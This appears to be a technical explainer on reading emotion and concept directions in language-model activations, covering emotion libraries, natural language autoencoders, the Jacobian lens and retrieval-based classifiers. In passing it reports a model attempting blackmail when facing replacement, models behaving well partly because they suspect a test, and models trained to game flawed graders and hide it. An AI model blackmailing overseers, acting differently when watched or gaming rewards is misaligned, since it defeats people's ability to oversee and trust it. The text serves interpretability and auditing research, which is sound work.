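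Scores at the colon correlate with scores on the reply, so the colon is a good place to look for what the model is about to express. But the model can discuss the user's desperation in a calm voice, and the score for "loving" also rose on this message. To test whether the replies sound desperate, we would need to generate several and have someone who hasn't seen the scores judge them.

Adding the "desperate" direction to Claude's activations made blackmail more common, so the direction can affect what Claude does. But in that test the assistant was about to be replaced, while here the user is about to lose a home. To find out whether the model acts on desperation in this case, we would remove the direction and check whether a specific choice changes, such as whether the reply suggests emergency housing. We would then compare the result with the effects of removing "afraid" and of removing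 random directions of the same size.

The last claim is that the model is *in that state*. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity that would amount to an emotional state of the assistant, although later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones, which might serve the same function. A score at a single colon can't show a lasting state, even in this functional sense. Whether the model feels anything is a further question. The training stories describe desperate characters, so a model that has learned to predict such stories could have this direction whether or not it feels anything.

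Evidence that a model represents a concept doesn't by itself show that the concept describes anyone in the text or that the model uses it to choose a response. A model can represent desperation while processing a dictionary entry in which nobody is desperate. It can also suggest emergency housing because of the word "eviction", without using any information about how the user feels.

### Common misreadings

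#### Whose state it is

The emotion directions respond to the emotions of authors, characters, assistants and users, so a high score doesn't identify whose emotion it reflects. A high score for desperation could come from a desperate character in a cheerful author's story, or from a desperate user talking to a calm assistant.

The position of a token helps only somewhat in telling whose reaction a label describes, because the assistant's reaction can show up in the activations on the user's own words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists words an activation makes a model more likely to say. They applied it to a user's happy report that "all my pain is gone" after 8,000 mg of Tylenol. At the word "is", the list included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For the base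 model, before its training as an assistant, the list at the same word was "pain", "now" and "feels". In nine messages from bereaved users with practical questions, words of sympathy also appeared before the message had ended.

#### Mention taken for use

A text can mention a concept without expressing it, as a history of the word "desperate" does. Activations can still reflect the concept strongly, even when the text explicitly rejects it. Gurnee and colleagues told models *not* to think about one of 40 things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying an unrelated sentence. In nearly every trial, the forbidden concept still reached the lens's top five words at some point.

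One precaution is to use input texts that contain no emotion words. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* does this and prompts the model to express different emotions about the texts, so that differences in the texts can't explain differences in the activations. If the prompt names the emotion, though, that word could still explain them.

#### Labels that are too wide or too narrow

If the classifier detects only money trouble, the label "desperate" is too wide, and the classifier will miss a desperate climber. Low recall on some kinds of desperate text suggests this problem. The label is too narrow if the classifier detects any kind of distress, because it will then count a grieving widow as desperate. False matches on related concepts like grief are a sign of this. A classifier can have both problems at once, and an average over all the test texts may not show either one.

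#### Neighbours that rise together

Matches for "desperate", "afraid" and "panicked" on the same passage don't count as three findings, but reporting only the highest of them makes the result look more specific than it is. If their scores are too close to distinguish, "some kind of distress" is a more accurate label than any of the three.

#### A low score read as absence

Suppose that 10% of messages are desperate and that a classifier has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If a message doesn't match, the chance that it is desperate is

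0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.999) ≈ 3%

This is lower than 10%, but far from zero. It also assumes that the message resembles the ones used to measure recall.

A model can use a concept that a tool fails to find. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked what came next, the model answered "unacceptable", an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top words. When they asked which part of speech came next, "adjective" appeared among them at three places in the same passage.

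### The emotion study in the press

Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person and depend on emotion directions. They add that the mechanisms may differ greatly from those in the human brain. In terms of the six claims, they argue that Claude represents emotions and acts on them, but leave open whether it feels them.

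Some accounts of the study go further, such as InfoQ's *Anthropic Paper Examines Behavioral Impact of Emotion-Like Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026), which describes the directions as "specific brain activity patterns". Claude has no brain, and the directions are differences between averages of activations. A reader who took the phrase literally could conclude that researchers had recorded an emotion, when they had computed a direction from stories about fictional characters.

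The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* uses more careful wording, such as "something like emotion" and "appears to express". But a picture caption calls the patterns "functional feelings", and in everyday English a feeling is something that someone experiences. The caption also says the patterns help Claude solve complex problems. The study's summary lists effects on preferences, blackmail, cheating and flattery, but no improvement in problem-solving.

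The Luo Lab at Stanford concludes that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models. The blackmail experiment supports this if it means watching the "desperate" score and lowering it when necessary, but not if it means treating a patient. The lab considers it debatable whether we can learn about emotional computations in brains from those in language models.

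### Emotion directions and sentiment

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (November 2026), Khan, Ather and colleagues asked whether two small Qwen2.5 models use emotion directions when they judge whether a text is positive or negative. The title suggests a claim about the models' state, but the experiments test whether the models represent sentiment and act on it.

Researchers computed directions for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust from 7,417 labelled texts by subtracting the average of the other seven emotions from each. They then trained a classifier to predict sentiment from a text's eight scores. In a separate test, they removed the directions from the activations and measured how many more of the model's own judgements became wrong than when they removed random directions.

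| | Tweets, 0.5B model | Tweets, 3B model | Film reviews, 0.5B model | Film reviews, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from eight emotion scores | 88.7% | 90.7% | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy from random directions | 53.1% | 54.2% | 63.1% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy from the whole activation | 91.7% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 91.3% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing emotion directions | 2.4 points | 1.1 points | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |

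The emotion scores clearly contain information about sentiment. The evidence that the models use the emotion directions is weaker. Removing these directions completely lowered performance on tweets by more than 9 points, compared with less than 1 for random directions, but it also changed the activations about 6 times as much in the smaller model and 23 times as much in the larger one. In a fairer test, shown in the last row of the table, the researchers removed only part of the emotion directions so that both changes were the same size, and most of the effect disappeared. After correction for eight comparisons, the results remained significant for tweets but not for film reviews.

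It is also unclear whether "emotion" is the right label for what they removed. Between 41% and 67% of the squared length of an ordinary sentiment direction lies in the space spanned by the emotion directions, compared with about 1% or less for random directions. Removing "emotion" therefore also removes a lot of plain positivity and negativity. Khan and colleagues conclude that they have not established "a uniquely emotional mechanism". Removing directions for something else that varies in real text, such as topic, would be a stricter comparison than removing random ones.

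They combined the emotion directions into one that runs from negative emotions to positive ones. In the smaller model, its cosine similarity with the sentiment direction for tweets was only 0.08, but rose to 0.72 after they removed the main component of variation in neutral texts. Without this step, the library would have contained a direction labelled "positive emotion" that was almost at right angles to positive sentiment. Yet the step hardly changed the accuracy of the eight-score classifier, probably because a trained classifier can cancel out a component that all eight scores share. High accuracy for the group therefore doesn't guarantee that each direction fits its label.

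The scores also had limited practical value. On 20,000 Amazon reviews, a classifier that combined these scores with the model's own judgement was between 0.3 points worse and 1.6 points better than one that used only the model's judgement.

### What a fixed list hides

A library can return only the labels that someone put into it. Sofroniew and colleagues suppose that language models also represent hunger and disorientation, but did not study these states. If a story is about a starving man, a library of emotions may return the nearest label ("desperate") or nothing. The reader cannot tell from either result that a label is missing.

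In the blackmail test, an emotion library can report "desperate" or "calm". When Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a version of the test, the words included "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". They removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments similar to "fake" and "fictional", such as "scenario" and "simulation". The share of responses in which Claude called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Claude had behaved well partly because it recognised that the scenario was artificial, and an emotion library has no label for that recognition.

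For a small library, we can estimate how much is missing by checking how well its directions reconstruct an activation. If 171 directions leave most of a 4,096-number activation unexplained, the model represents a lot that the library doesn't label, though much of this may be grammar or punctuation. The check is useless with 33,732 directions, because that many directions can reconstruct almost any activation.

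Three methods from 2026 avoid choosing the labels in advance.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it at Anthropic in May. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

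1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, and teaches the reconstructor to use them.

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first had another Claude model summarize the text leading up to each activation and trained both parts on these summaries. At this stage, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. The rest of the training raised this to 60–80%.

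Nothing in this procedure rewards true descriptions, so the two parts could have developed a private code that looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

#### Tests

One test used a poem in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to rhyme with "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, which the model had not yet written. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The next line then often ended in "mouse" or "house", but the change worked only about half the time and some of the lines were garbled.

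The descriptions also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. They referred to the user's supposed native language long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

In another test, an automated auditor had to discover the hidden goal of a deliberately misaligned model. With the autoencoder, the auditor sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, whereas a sparse autoencoder didn't help. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its output may have come from its own memory of the secret documents as well as from the activations.

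#### Fluent and wrong

The descriptions often contain false statements, usually invented details within a correct general theme. For a text about Korean history, one description cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

A false detail can still help with reconstruction. A mention of the wrong Korean chronicle points the reconstructor towards Korean history, which is most of the information required. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text also harmed it, and the differences were too noisy to use for checking a single claim. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

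A description of the eviction message might say that the user is facing eviction after losing a job at a warehouse. Anyone who has the message can see that the warehouse is invented. But if the description adds that the model "is alarmed", readers have nothing to check that claim against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the accuracy only of claims about the text, so their figures may not apply to claims about the model.

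They indirectly tested one such claim, that the model suspects it is being evaluated. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of any of them mentioned an evaluation. On this measure, more than 5% of responses counted in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned being tested. The measure also rose and fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from this suspicion.

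The rule flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, but both were conversations about how to design evaluations, so the matches reflected discussion of evaluations rather than suspicion of being evaluated. The rule also produces more false matches as the number of descriptions grows, just as a maximum over tokens does when there are more tokens. The measure can miss cases too. In the blackmail test, it found less suspicion than appeared openly in the model's output, partly because few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant sentences.

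Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The title of the paper it summarizes refers only to explanations of activations, which fits the evidence better.

The compute required also limits the method. Applying it to Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half of training on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token is impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

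### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, from July 2026, finds a direction for every token in a model's vocabulary without any labelled examples. It is based on how a small change to an activation affects what the model writes, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues computed, for each layer, the average

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

over a thousand texts. Here h is an activation at that layer and h_final is an activation at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. J is a table of numbers that converts a change in the first into the average change in the second. To score a word, we multiply h by J and take the dot product with the word's output weights. (The full method also rescales the result.)

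Suppose that each activation has two numbers, that J has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), and that the output weights for "rent" are (1, 1). J turns the activation (1, 2) into (1, 4), so "rent" scores 5. The direction (3, 1) gives the same score when applied to the original activation, since 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The lens is therefore a concept library with one direction per token, labelled with that token.

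Averaging over many texts picks out what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, though the model may not say the word next, or at all. The researchers added the direction for "lightning" to a user's message that asked whether the model could detect an implanted thought. The model didn't mention lightning until the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. A high score on the lens therefore shows that the model is poised to express a concept, but not necessarily that it is about to.

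#### Tests

When Claude had to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" appeared in the lens before the answer. Replacing the "soccer" component with an equal amount of "rugby" changed the answer to "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

The researchers also split ordinary concept directions into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. So a typical concept direction may consist mostly of information that the model can't easily report.

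The lens also works as a screening tool. On a model trained to please flawed grading systems and hide that it does so, "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words even for an arithmetic question. They never appeared for a similar model without that training. The comparison matters because the lens, like any library, always ranks some word first.

#### Known errors

Because each label is a single token, "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. The lens also doesn't show how the words relate. "Threat", "user" and "landlord" could mean that the landlord threatened the user or the reverse. Some lists make no sense to a human reader. In roughly the first third of the layers the output is mostly noise, and in the last few it is the next word.

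The lens can also miss concepts that the model uses automatically. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues describe an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made Claude misidentify the language of a Spanish passage, but Claude still wrote in Spanish when it only had to continue the passage.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, contributed to the same commentary and replicated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and sees it mainly as a source of hypotheses. The method is still changing, and Neuronpedia (2026), a site that hosts such tools, released a revised version in October.

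### Classifiers built on request

The third method builds a classifier only when someone asks for one. *Retrieval is Enough*, from July 2026, gives a language model agent called HARP a database of 26 million activations and tools for averaging and subtracting them. Each activation is stored with the text around its token.

To find out what an activation contains, HARP retrieves the most similar activations in the database and looks for a common theme in their texts. It then computes a direction for that theme, removes it from the activation and searches again. In one example, it found music first, then artists, then charts and radio. HARP isn't given the text that produced the activation, so it can't just summarise that text. Each theme comes with a direction and a list of retrieved examples, which a person can check.

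To detect a concept that someone names, HARP computes a difference in means from 25 sentence pairs like the gender pairs described earlier. On ten AxBench concepts, the paper compared this method with a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

| Method | AUROC, all negatives | AUROC, hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.892 | 0.856 |
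| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen by label | 0.704 | 0.693 |

HARP's advantage was largest on hard negatives, but each concept had only two to eight of them. The comparison also leaves out a language model that simply reads the text, a method that did well on the full AxBench. In a different task, the oracle and HARP had to guess a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. The oracle was right or close 80% of the time, and HARP was right or close 73% of the time.

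Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by 10%, and that the wording can suggest an answer. Asking an oracle whether an activation contains desperation is therefore riskier than asking what it contains.

HARP has no fixed list of labels, but it depends on its database. The first version contained few legal texts, and HARP failed to identify the subjects of bills from the US Congress. Adding a small set of legal documents fixed this. The failure was easy to notice because the researchers knew what the bills were about. With an unknown text, HARP would probably have returned the nearest theme it had, just as a fixed library returns the nearest label. HARP can also only find concepts that are captured by a single direction or a small set of directions.

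When classifiers can be built on request, researchers can easily keep trying new ones until one matches. They should therefore report how many they tried and test the final one on texts they did not use to choose it.

### Reporting one match

A report of a match should let the reader see which of the six claims it supports. Here is an invented example for the eviction message:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
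| Concept definition | A person urgently needs a way out of a bad situation and sees almost none |
| Classifier | Difference in means, from 500 desperate messages and 500 others, half of which describe money trouble without desperation |
| Model, layer and token | Llama-3-8B, layer 15, last token of the user's message |
| Threshold | 3.4 standard deviations above the background average; this message scored 4.6 |
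| False positive rate | 0.12% (61 of 50,000 new messages without desperation) |
| Recall | 70% (140 of 200 new desperate messages) |
| Number of concepts tried | One, chosen before scoring |
| Controls passed | AUROC of 0.91 among messages about money and 0.89 among messages about other things; score 3.5 standard deviations above what "afraid" predicts; a reader who had not seen the score found that the definition applies |
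| Not tested | Whether the reply expresses desperation; whether removing the direction changes the reply |
| Claim made | The message expresses the user's desperation, and the model's activation contains information about it |

The definition of "desperate" leaves out readiness to try anything, so a match gives no reason to expect that the user will do something reckless. About 74% of the classifier's matches will be correct if one message in 200 is desperate, but only about 23% will be correct if one in 2,000 is.

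An article could report the result this way: "The message scored above our threshold for desperation, as do about one in 800 messages that don't express desperation. A reader who had not seen the score also judged the user to be desperate."
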